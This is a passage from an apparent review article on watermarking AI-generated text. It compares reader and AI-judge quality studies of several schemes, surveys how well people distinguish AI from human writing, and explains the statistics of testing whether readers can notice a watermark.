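| Watermark | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | Mistral-7B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, list from the previous token | 37 | 52 | 57 |
| Red-green, one fixed list | 17 | 52 | 54 |
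| Gumbel-max | 23 | 59 | 49 |
| EXP-Edit | 49 | 57 | 54 |
| POSTMARK, 12% insertions | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| *Entropy per token, in bits* | *3.6* | *1.6* | *1.4* |

Because ties count in the watermark's favour, a harmless watermark should score somewhat above 50. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Even so, the two red-green schemes did far worse on the base model than on the chatbots, as the base model's higher entropy would suggest. One fixed-list answer about a Colorado mountain repeated "Mount of Snow is peak of Mount" over and over. A reader would reject that passage at once, probably without thinking of a watermark.

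The AI judge's high scores for POSTMARK are probably inflated. Watermarking lengthened GPT-4's texts from about 301 tokens to 507, and Chang and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour longer texts, although their prompt told the judge to ignore length. AI judges can also favour text by related models, and GPT-4o had inserted the words that GPT-4-Turbo then judged. The human annotators gave POSTMARK much lower scores than the AI judge did, but they agreed that fewer insertions were better. The AI judge's score fell from 84 when the insertions equalled 6% of the word count to 55 when they equalled 30%.

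An AI judge may therefore be useful for ranking different strengths of the same watermark. But it is a poor substitute for people when testing whether readers would notice the watermark at all, because it may react to features that people overlook and miss features that bother them.

### Does distortion explain the results?

If a watermark harms text by changing the model's word probabilities, readers should choose text with a non-distortionary watermark as often as unwatermarked text, and choose text with a distortionary watermark less often as the watermark gets stronger. The table goes roughly from non-distortionary watermarks to the strongest distortionary ones. Where possible, it gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which readers preferred the watermarked text, so that results with and without ties are comparable.

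| Watermark | Who judged | Result for the watermarked text |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, non-distortionary | Paid raters | No significant difference |
| SynthID-Text, public version (Nemecek and colleagues) | AI judge | 50.1% and 51.5% |
| TextSeal | Paid raters | 50.9% |
| EXP-Edit, designed to be non-distortionary | AI judge | 27% |
| Topic-based red-green | Human evaluators | 0.12–0.28 points lower on one model, about equal on the other |
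| Red-green, δ = 4, chatbot | Nine students | 38% |
| Red-green, δ = 4, base model | AI judge | 27% |

The human results fit the prediction. Readers showed no preference with the two non-distortionary schemes and a clear one with the strong red-green watermark. However, the studies also differed in other ways that could have contributed to this gap. The students had to pick one text from each pair, they read pairs selected for a strong watermark, and they judged text from a weaker chatbot than the one in Meta's study.

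Kuditipudi and colleagues designed EXP-Edit to leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but Singh and Zou's judge preferred the unwatermarked text 67.5% of the time and the watermarked text 25.3%, almost the same as for the red-green scheme. Singh and Zou conclude that even methods designed to be distortion-free degrade the text in practice.

A difference in sampling settings is another possible cause. Chang and colleagues note that the published EXP-Edit code draws from the model's full range of tokens by default. Many other setups use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. Singh and Zou ran the code with its default parameters. If they generated the unwatermarked texts with nucleus sampling, the watermarked texts would have been more erratic regardless of the watermark. Their example starts as an advertisement for land in North Carolina and wanders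 into a profile of the Australian politician Scott Morrison. This is consistent with the sampling explanation, since a base model that draws from its full range of tokens is prone to such jumps.

Trained classifiers in the same study gave similar results. Singh and Zou trained a small neural network on labelled examples to separate watermarked from unwatermarked texts without the key. It was right 71% of the time for the strong red-green watermark and more than 80% for EXP-Edit. A simpler classifier managed about 56% for red-green and nearly 75% for EXP-Edit. It is odd that EXP-Edit was easier to detect, since it preserves the model's probabilities while the red-green watermark multiplies some of them by 55, but a mismatch in sampling settings could easily explain this.

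The comparison by Chang and colleagues partly tests this explanation. Their unwatermarked texts for EXP-Edit had a different average length from those for the other schemes, which suggests that the researchers generated a separate set for EXP-Edit, probably with matching settings. On the base model, EXP-Edit won or tied 49% of the time, compared with 32.5% in Singh and Zou's test. The red-green scheme did about equally badly in both, at 37% and 32.6%. The two tests used different models and judges, so these results don't prove the explanation.

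Gumbel-max is another apparent exception, at 23% on the base model. Chang and colleagues found that it produced excessive repetition, which is likely in their setup because they seeded the random numbers with only the previous token. A common word such as "the" therefore gave the same seed each time it appeared. The guarantee for single tokens does not prevent the loops that repeated seeds can cause. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw a related effect in red-green text. When the green list depended on a single token, the text became less varied as the boost grew. Longer contexts reduced the problem, and TextSeal uses three tokens.

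The term "non-distortionary" is a poor guide to what readers will see unless it applies to whole passages and the comparison text was generated with the same sampling settings. Under those conditions, ranking watermarks by how much they distort the text matches the quality ratings fairly well. The best evidence comes from experiments that varied the strength of one watermark and kept the model, prompts and judge the same. AI judges rated the text lower as Singh and Zou raised the boost and as Chang and colleagues inserted more words. None of the studies covered here repeated such an experiment with a large group of human readers.

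In *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, an AI judge rated the topic-based text above SynthID-Text on every quality and about the same as unwatermarked text. That would mean SynthID-Text scored below unwatermarked text, which shouldn't happen on average in its non-distortionary configuration. The cause could be the settings, the use of a single key or the judge's preferences.

Text distorted by a watermark can even seem better than unwatermarked text. In *Look It Up* (2026), the model Gemma 4 31B judged how believable product reviews and social media posts were as human writing. Although the watermark was strong (a boost of δ = 6), the judge found most pairs nearly equal and gave the watermarked texts a small, consistent advantage. The researchers suggest that the boost pushed the model away from its most predictable words, which made the writing look slightly less like AI.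 The two sets of texts also had different sampling settings, so the watermark may not have caused the advantage. But if the explanation is right, readers who want natural-sounding text and readers who want polished text could prefer different versions, and an average of their preferences would show little difference.

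## How well readers tell AI writing from human writing

Researchers and newspapers usually ask people whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and seldom ask them to find a watermark. Ordinary readers tend to do slightly better than guessing, but a few people who write with chatbots every day are rarely wrong.

### Ordinary readers

In some of the best-known experiments, readers did no better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, summarises two such studies. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-introductions and were right 50–52% of the time. In Porter and Machery (2024), readers judged poems and were right 46.6% of the time. They also rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

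The newsletter writer Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that readers who score below chance must see some difference between AI and human poems but mislabel which is which. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find AI poems easier to follow and mistake the difficulty of human poems for machine incoherence. The difference readers saw was faint, though, since reversing every answer would have raised their score only to 53.4%.

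The most recent overview, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), covers 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026 and found through the Scopus database. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. In one, 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts were right 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a partner who could be a person or an AI. Participants who knew in advance that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%.

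The figure of two out of 24 makes readers look worse than they were, because of how Ramos calculated the margins of error. Most studies reported only pooled accuracy, so Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each had judged. In one study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the margin of error extends down to about 33%, so Ramos counted the study as inconclusive. The result for two poetry critics who both picked out the AI poem is inconclusive for the same reason. The method is cautious, since a reader's judgments are not independent, but an inconclusive result can mean either that the readers lacked skill or that there were too few of them.

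Readers typically do a little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. Ramos calculates an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by the number of readers, for application statements, academic manuscripts and essays. In a typical study, by Fiedler and Döpke (2025), 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic writing and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

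### Thirty pages of a novel

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers do better with more text, using the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each opening ran to about 8,000 words and had two English versions, the published translation and one made with two AI coding agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two of the openings in full, one after the other, and said after each version whether a person or a machine had translated it.

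Readers were right in 34 of 60 cases. After finishing both versions, they were asked which was more likely to be the AI's, and 17 of 30 answers were correct. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but the study was small, and 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 73%. Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as 8 of the 20 guesses they called "very" or "extremely" confident were wrong.

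In 28 of 30 comparisons, the reader thought the translation they preferred was the human one. All 11 readers who preferred the AI translation believed a person had written it, and 17 of the 19 who preferred the human translation identified it correctly. The readers' accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often they preferred the human translation.

### Readers who write with chatbots

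Russell and colleagues found people who do much better. They took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. They had a model write a counterpart to each, with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, in the style of the same publication. Annotators saw the 300 articles one at a time, in random order and without knowing about the pairing. For each article, they judged whether a person or AI wrote it, rated their confidence, highlighted evidence and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They had no training and never learned which answers were right.

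The first five annotators judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four rarely used chatbots or never used them for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well. On average, the five experienced annotators caught 93% of the AI articles in this batch and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

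The five then judged four more batches of 60. By majority vote they misjudged only one of the 300 articles, a piece by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro that they took for human. This is the study's best-known result, but individually the five made about 140 mistakes in 1,500 judgments, an accuracy of about 91%. If five readers are each right 91% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300. Voting can therefore account for most of the rise from 91% to nearly 100%.

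In their explanations, the annotators most often cited vocabulary that models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also cited formulaic sentences and structures, including vaguely optimistic conclusions, and a lack of originality. The inexperienced annotators looked at vocabulary too, but they treated any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true, and they flagged many human articles because they took a neutral tone as evidence of AI.

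Two of the batches tested whether disguising the text made it harder to detect. In one, GPT-4o's articles went through an extra round of paraphrasing, and the annotators' scores hardly changed. In the other, o1-pro wrote from a prompt designed to make its articles sound human. By majority vote, the annotators still identified all 30 as AI-written, but individual annotators' results varied widely.

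| Batch of AI articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by each annotator, on average | Caught by the weakest annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 74% | 0% |

One annotator accounts for most of the decline in the last two rows. This person caught nearly all the AI articles in the first three batches, but treated informal writing as a sign of a human author and missed every humanized article. The other four adapted, and some of them noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where the model also uses "notes" and "explains".

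### Press quizzes

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that reached far more people than any of these studies. It showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair they liked better. One was by a well-known author, such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin or Carl Sagan. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the other after seeing the original and, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, being prompted to "craft its own version using its own voice". SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* reports that, among more than 86,000 people, 54% preferred the AI passages.

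The results for individual pairs, which one quiz taker copied down in *Problems with AI prose*, give a more mixed picture.

| Human author | Preferred the human passage | Preferred the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

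The AI average here is 51%, and without the Sagan pair it would be 48%. These percentages changed as more people took the quiz, which may be why they don't match the 54%. In these figures, Claude's lead depends on one of the five pairs, the one with Sagan's popular science passage. Even the post's author, who preferred the human writing throughout, found that passage the least impressive of the five originals.

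Many people treated the *Times* quiz as a detection test, but it asked which passages they preferred, so choosing Claude's was not a mistake. SmarterX wrote that the *Times* had asked readers to identify which passage was which, although Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* explains that takers were not supposed to guess. Even that post's title treats preferring the AI passages as failing a test of whether one is human. *Problems with AI prose* asked readers to report their "score", and a commenter announced a 5 out of 5 for choosing the human passage every time.

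Read thinks people want to prefer human writing, so they first decide which passage sounds human and then like it better. If so, a quiz about preference would measure how accurate people's ideas about AI style are. In the novel study, readers nearly always took their favourite version for the human one. That fits Read's account, but it would fit just as well if they had judged quality first and then assumed that the better text was human. At least one person who took the *Times* quiz did neither. Wageman, in *AI and beauty*, was fairly sure which of the first two passages was the AI's and wanted to pick it anyway.

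Better evidence on this comes from an experiment described in MITSMR Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI, along with a statement of who had written it, which was sometimes false. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and liked them best when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. These readers didn't need to guess the author, so a mistaken guess is unlikely to be the whole reason they liked the AI stories.

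Other quizzes did ask readers to identify AI writing. The *Columbia Journalism Review* showed its readers the openings of five news stories and asked which came from the news site and which from ChatGPT. The average score over nearly 1,500 responses was about 60%, which is clearly above chance for those five items, but another five might have been easier or harder.

In a July 2026 test on passages from the middle of news stories, Petrovic (2026) found that 64% of all answers were right, compared with 66% among people who finished a round of ten. About half of the 216 answers from abandoned rounds must have been right, so people who were guessing evidently left early. Counting only finished rounds would therefore have slightly overstated the average player's accuracy. Accuracy also rose with reading time, from 55% to 75%, according to *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*. Careful reading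 might help, or people who are good at the task might enjoy it and take longer.

### A test with no human text

Readers can pick one text as human slightly more often than another even when both writers used AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a Claude chatbot. About half saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission. Then 251 judges, who weren't told that all the writers had used the chatbot, read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

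The chatbot wrote most of the text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a message from the chatbot, the unwarned writers' pieces averaged 0.978 and the warned writers' 0.953. Tabach found no difference between the groups in vocabulary, sentence structure or use of pronouns, and concludes that the judges picked up something these measures don't capture.

That is possible, but the result may also come from chance differences between the people in each group. Tabach's test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 1 in 4,000, but it treats the 1,999 answers as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces by 21 writers. Each unwarned writer's piece appeared in about 110 comparisons, so one unusually stiff piece could lose that group many votes. If pieces vary in how human they seem by enough to shift a piece's share of votes by about ten percentage points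 either way, dividing the writers into two groups at random would typically move the overall result by about three points. The observed gap from 50% was only four points. A repeat with many more writers would settle the question. The judges were not detecting AI, since an AI had written nearly all of both texts.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy figures in this section range from below 50% to about 95%.

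| Readers | Texts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery's non-experts | Poems | 46.6% |
| Jakesch and colleagues' participants | Self-introductions | 50–52% |
| Four annotators who did not write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | Magazine and news articles | 52% |
| Avid readers (Ferstler and colleagues) | 8,000-word openings of novels | 57% |
| Lecturers (Fiedler and Döpke) | German academic excerpts | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human ones |
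| Readers of CJR | Openings of news stories | 60% |
| Visitors to an online test (Petrovic) | Passages from news stories | 64% |
| Five annotators who often wrote with AI (Russell and colleagues) | The same articles as the other four | 95% |

Experience with AI writing is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Russell and colleagues had two groups judge the same 60 articles under the same instructions, and the experienced group was right 95% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. Only nine people took part, so the study can't show how common such skill is. It also can't show that writing with chatbots produces the skill, since people who notice style may also be drawn to editing work.

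In the novel study, longer text did not increase readers' preference for the human translation, although FlowingData (2026) suggested that the *Times* passages were too short to show a difference and that longer ones would probably favour human writers. Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts (63%) and in 522 of 772 comparisons of matching chunks of about 300 words (68%). The longer text didn't make detection easy either.

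The clues that help readers tell AI writing from human writing vary by genre. News stories written by people follow conventions that a model can miss, such as repeating "says". A translation can seem foreign whether a person or a machine translated it. One reader noticed French sentence structure in a human translation from French and concluded that a machine had produced it, even though they thought it was the better version.

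Readers who can spot one model's writing may not be able to spot another's. One of the five experienced annotators relied heavily on spotting overused words and did not know which words Claude favours. On the Claude batch this person caught 80% of the AI articles, down from 97% with GPT-4o, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones, up from none. All the models in that study date from 2024. Ferstler and colleagues used much newer models, but also a different genre, type of reader and prompting, so their result doesn't show whether Russell and colleagues' annotators would still do well with newer models.

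The effort put into producing AI text may matter as much as the model. Russell and colleagues' basic prompt gave the model only a title, subtitle, length and publication. In the novel study, one agent wrote a style guide for each excerpt, another translated it in pieces, and both then reviewed the result and sent weak parts back for revision. This removes many of the habits that show up in a first draft. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen texts, removes even more. In an interview published by the University of Michigan, a researcher says that after the team trained a model on one author's books, experts' preferences shifted sharply, and they often preferred the AI's writing for its style and overall quality. The training cost about $81 per author.

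### Misleading cues and false suspicion

Em dashes are probably the best-known supposed sign of AI. In the novel study, one reader preferred the human translation but thought a machine had written it because it used em dashes. Others believed that AI avoids swearing. Readers who gave reasons of this kind were right 5 times and wrong 5 times. Complaints about voice and emotional tone appeared in 2 correct explanations and 5 incorrect ones, some from readers who found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical". Reasons tied to the text itself were more reliable. Readers who mentioned an overly literal translation were right 6 of 9 times, and those who mentioned bad grammar or sentence flow were right 7 of 11 times, although these numbers are too small to prove much.

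To show that a stylistic habit is a sign of AI writing, one needs to know how often people have it too. In an August 2026 study quoted by Gruber (2026), *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles from summaries, then compared them with the originals, 1.2 million words in all. It also compared the AI versions with journalism from other outlets, to avoid mistaking its own habits for everyone's. Without such a comparison, someone who has heard that AI uses a lot of em dashes may suspect anyone who uses them.

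Even good readers wrongly suspect many human texts when AI texts are rare. Nearly all the tests above used equal numbers of human and AI texts, but real collections are seldom so balanced. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* checked 310 guest columns from three American newspapers with Pangram, a commercial AI detector that uses no watermark key. Pangram rated 260 as fully human, 10 as at least 80% AI and 40 as partly AI, according to the summary in beSpacific (2026). The table leaves out the 40 partly AI columns and shows how readers would do on the other 270 at the error rates measured in the studies.

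| Reader | AI columns suspected | Human columns suspected | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experienced annotator | 9 of 10 | 15 of 260 | 37% |
| University lecturer | 6 of 10 | 94 of 260 | 6% |
| Annotator who does not write with AI | 6 of 10 | 135 of 260 | 4% |

The calculation assumes that Pangram was right and that readers would be as suspicious as they were in a test where half the texts came from AI. People who expect few AI texts would presumably flag fewer texts and so catch fewer of the AI ones. The panel of five would do much better, since its majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, although its true rate of false flags could be as high as 2%.

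A novelist wrongly suspected of using AI, perhaps because of em dashes, can expect lower ratings for the same text. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people judge creative writing more harshly if they believe AI produced it, and that this bias is hard to remove. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) adds that the penalty appears even when the text is identical.

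Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4% of them, the reviewer claimed that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and 6% for gardening books. Some reviewers cited solid evidence, such as an author who does not seem to exist or text copied from a chatbot. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. A shopper can't easily tell which kind of review they are reading. The book with the most accusations still had 4.1 stars overall.

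Readers' suspicions are sometimes right. Semafor also reports that *Financial Times* readers questioned whether AI had written a guest column, and the newspaper acknowledged that someone had used AI to shorten it. Stories like this encourage people to trust their instincts, and wrong guesses seldom get a public correction.

### Why the skill does not carry over to watermarks

Experienced readers are good at telling AI writing from human writing because models have habits that differ from people's. Suppose a model uses "crucial" in 40% of its articles and journalists use it in 5% of theirs (both figures are invented). Seeing the word then multiplies the odds that AI wrote the article by 8 (40/5). A few clues of that strength make the answer nearly certain.

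A reader may instead know that the model wrote every passage and want to find the watermarked one. With a non-distortionary watermark, "crucial" appears on average in 40% of the watermarked articles and 40% of the others, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that a passage is watermarked. The same is true of vague conclusions or any other habit the reader has learned, however much more common it is in AI writing than in human writing.

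Having readers vote as a panel doesn't help either, because voting only enlarges an advantage they already have. If five independent readers are each right 55% of the time when choosing between two passages, their majority is right 59% of the time. The majority stays at 50% if each reader is right only half the time.

Russell and colleagues also show that readers can identify AI text without a watermark. For the first three batches, they ran the models at temperature 0, which leaves no randomness for a scheme like SynthID-Text to use, and the readers' majority vote still identified all 90 AI articles.

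A distortionary watermark can change how often a model uses its most probable words, so a reader who looks for AI style might pick the wrong passage as the watermarked one. A red-green boost tends to move probability from a model's most probable words to less probable ones, as it did with "overcast" and "grey". If "crucial" is one of the most probable words, it will on average become slightly rarer in the watermarked text. A reader who always picked the passage with the most AI habits would then choose the watermarked one slightly less often than chance. At the boosts providers might plausibly use, the effect would be too small to notice.

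Goedecke's quiz can't directly show how well experienced readers detect watermarks, because it recorded nothing about its visitors. Many of them came from a technical blog or Hacker News and probably used chatbots often. If that experience had helped much, the average score would not have been so close to chance.

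## What a reader test can and cannot establish about a watermark

After the reshuffle, 73 people averaged 3.40 out of ten on Goedecke's quiz, which is close to chance, and Goedecke concluded that they were guessing. With 73 people, the average would probably have been clearly above chance only if they noticed the watermark fairly often, so the result doesn't rule out that they noticed it occasionally.

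### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a reader notices the watermark in a share $d$ of the questions, answers those correctly and guesses on the rest. With three options,

$$\text{accuracy} = d + \frac{1-d}{3} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2d}{3}$$

A reader who notices one watermark in twenty is right 36.7% of the time, only slightly more often than someone who guesses.

The table shows how many answers a test needs for an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes six questions per reader.

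| Share noticed ($d$) | Accuracy | Answers needed | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.7% | 100 | 17 |
| 10% | 40.0% | 400 | 67 |
| 5% | 36.7% | 1,600 | 270 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 9,900 | 1,650 |
| 1% | 34.0% | 39,000 | 6,500 |

Halving the share noticed roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The 73 people gave 730 answers in total. A test of that size can reliably detect an accuracy of about 38% or more, which means noticing the watermark about 7% of the time. If they had noticed it 5% of the time, the test would have had about a 50% chance of missing the effect.

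A test with three options requires less reading than a test with two. With two options, a reader who notices 5% of watermarks is right 52.5% of the time, and the test needs about 3,100 answers. Readers would have to read about 6,300 passages in total, compared with about 4,800 in the three-option test.

One person's ten answers are almost no evidence of whether that person can detect a watermark. Someone who scores 3 could be guessing, or could be noticing the watermark nearly half the time and having bad luck on the other questions. A score of 7 or more could count as a sign of skill, because people who guess reach it only 2% of the time. But a reader who notices one watermark in five would reach 7 in only about 12% of attempts. Testing that reader properly takes about 100 questions, which is 90,000 words if each question has three 300-word passages.

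### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether the scores contradict the assumption that everyone is guessing. If they don't, the assumption may be true or the test may be too small to show that it's false. A tester who wants to support the claim that readers don't notice a watermark needs an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that they do.

The tester first sets a limit, for example that readers notice the watermark 5% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of 36.7%. The tester then checks whether the scores contradict the assumption that readers are at least that accurate. To do this, the tester calculates the highest accuracy still compatible with the data (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval) and checks that it is below 36.7%. With 1,300 answers, the test passes if the observed accuracy is at most about 34.4%, which would happen about 80% of the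 time if readers were purely guessing.

The limit should reflect what would matter in use. Someone who reads twenty chatbot answers a day would notice the watermark about once a day at 5% and once every five days at 1%. Experimenters must set the limit before they see the scores, because otherwise they could choose one that the scores meet.

Goedecke set no limit on how often readers could notice the watermark. The 730 quiz answers are compatible with an accuracy of up to 36.9%, which corresponds to readers noticing the watermark up to 5.3% of the time and guessing otherwise. That result would narrowly fail a 5% limit and easily pass a 10% one.

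The later average of 3.44, from about 4,700 responses, is too far above chance for everyone to have been guessing. But an effect can be real and still too small to matter to a reader. The average comfortably passes an equivalence test, because it rules out readers noticing the watermark more than about 2% of the time.

The test also needs a lower limit, because readers might notice the watermark but take it for a sign of the unwatermarked text and score well below a third. Some readers of AI poems seem to have made a similar mistake. With limits of 30% and 36.7%, the test needs about 1,750 answers to give people who are guessing an 80% chance of passing.

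The five-point limit in Sander and colleagues' test of TextSeal applies to raters' net preference, not to how many of them noticed a difference.

### What positive controls add

All these calculations assume that people read the passages. Goedecke's quiz had no positive controls, so nobody knows how many visitors would have spotted an obvious watermark.

Controls let a tester correct for inattention. Suppose careful pilot readers always picked out the control passages, and people in the main test get 80% of them right. By the formula above, they noticed the difference in 70% of the controls. If the other 30% reflects people who weren't reading, an upper limit of 5% on how often people noticed the watermark across all answers becomes about 7% for careful readers (5 divided by 0.7). If people got only 45% of the controls right, they noticed about 17% of them, and the same 5% limit becomes about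 29%, so a chance score from that group would be almost no evidence that careful readers can't notice the watermark.

A control that switches to an unrelated news article, as in Dugan and colleagues' game, tests only whether readers are paying attention, while a red-green watermark with a strong boost also tests whether they are sensitive to word choice.

Better still, the tester could include a graded series of boosts, such as 2, 4 and 6, along with the watermark under test. If readers nearly always noticed a boost of 6, noticed 4 about a third of the time and never noticed 2 (invented figures), the tester would know roughly where the readers' threshold lies. But the extra items lengthen the test, and with six questions per reader, people will probably tolerate only one control each.

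### Thousands of readers on ten prompts

Goedecke's 4,700 responses all cover the same ten questions. Adding readers makes the estimate for those questions more precise, but it gives no information about other prompts.

Suppose a watermark causes a noticeable fault in the responses to one prompt in ten. Then 35% of tests with ten randomly chosen prompts would include none of the affected prompts, and adding readers to those tests would not reveal the problem. With sixty prompts, the chance of missing all the affected ones falls to about 0.2%.

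A small set of prompts can also produce an apparent effect when there is none. Some passages attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to the watermark, such as an odd opening. Suppose this typically shifts the share of people who choose a passage by ten percentage points in either direction. With only ten watermarked passages, the average accuracy would typically be about three points above or below a third, even with unlimited readers.

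Shared tastes among readers, like visitors who favoured option A, could explain the quiz's average of 3.44. The average is 1.1 percentage points above chance. Shared tastes that move a passage's share of clicks by only 3.4 points would typically produce an excess or shortfall of that size across ten questions. The calculation that put the average nearly five standard errors above chance treats only the readers as a random sample, although the passages are one too.

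The simplest remedy is to generate new passages for every answer. At Goedecke's rate of about two dollars for thirty passages, the 4,800 passages needed for 1,600 answers would cost about $320. If that is impractical, the tester should calculate the accuracy for each prompt and base the margin of error on how much it varies between prompts.

Results for each prompt can also help explain an average score. An average of 36.7% could mean that every reader notices 5% of watermarks, that one reader in twenty notices all of them, or that one prompt in twenty has a fault that everyone sees. A provider would want to know which. Skilled readers would have perfect scores, and nearly everyone would answer the faulty prompts correctly.

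Even sixty prompts may all be of one kind, and a result from them may not hold for other kinds of text. In *MARKMYWORDS*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) tuned several watermarks on 296 book reports, short stories and invented news articles so that an AI judge's ratings fell by no more than 1%. The same settings also worked for legal research, summaries of internet standards and book reports in French, but not for code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 17.5% of the programming tests without a watermark and 11% with the best red-green one. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 made 5–10% more mistakes with the red-green watermark.

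The benchmark used an AI judge and automatic tests, so it can't show what readers would notice. It does suggest that a result for one kind of prose may carry over to another, but that applying it to code would require a new test.

### Three separate properties

A test that meets all these conditions still concerns only one property of a watermark. There are three, and each needs its own measurement.

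| Property | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptibility | Can readers notice the watermark? | Forced-choice test with controls |
| Detectability | Can the key holder find it in unedited text? | Share of passages found, at a stated length and false-positive rate |
| Robustness | Can the key holder still find it after editing? | The same share, after a stated amount of editing |

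The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, also has separate measures for a watermark's imperceptibility and for its effectiveness, reliability and robustness. Providers who sign it must use an "imperceptible watermark" on all but very short text. The Code allows for the possibility that a watermark may be less reliable on free-form text of little more than 200 tokens than on very long text, but still requires one. A provider could therefore meet the imperceptibility requirement with a watermark that detectors often miss.

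Imperceptibility and detectability can combine in four ways.

| Do readers notice it? | Can the key holder find it? | Example | Reader test | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes, easily | Non-distortionary watermark in long, open-ended prose | Chance | Finds most passages |
| No | Rarely, because it is too weak | The same watermark in short factual answers | Chance | Finds few passages |
| Yes | Yes, easily | Red-green watermark with a very strong boost on a base model | Above chance | Finds nearly all passages |
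| Yes | Rarely | Red-green watermark on code | Above chance | Finds fewer than half |

Piet and colleagues' programming tests come close to the last combination. Their red-green watermark caused more programs to fail, and the detector found it in only 40% of them. Code gives the detector little evidence, but where several next tokens are plausible, a strong boost can make the model choose one that breaks the program. A programmer who ran the code would notice the failures but might not suspect a watermark.

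A chance score in a reader test does not show whether a watermark is strong but unnoticed or too weak for a detector to find, because readers are right a third of the time in both cases. The score would also be about a third if the tester forgot to turn the watermark on.

### Why detector scores belong in the report

To separate these possibilities, the tester has to run the detector on the passages that people read. Readers might answer a third of the questions correctly on a sixty-question test. If the detector finds the watermark in 57 of the 60 watermarked passages and wrongly flags 1 of the 120 others, the watermark was clearly there and readers missed it. If it finds only 9 of the 60, there may have been almost no watermark for readers to notice.

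Goedecke's post gives no detector scores, and the one score a Hacker News commenter quoted from the site is weak evidence about the quiz as a whole.

Testers can also compare readers' accuracy on passages with high and low detector scores. If people are reacting to the watermark, they should do better where it is stronger. The comparison is imperfect because high-scoring passages also tend to have more varied wording, which may attract clicks by itself.

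Reporting all this is much harder for a commercial product than for an open model, because providers restrict access to their detectors. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. A tester with access could still publish the share of passages in which the detector found a watermark, but not the individual scores.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets providers show compliance through documented internal tests. The authorities can review these tests, but this doesn't fill the gap for outsiders.

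### What measures a watermark's strength

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that a detection method should be described by how much text it needs and how its performance changes with length, not by a single accuracy figure for one set of texts.

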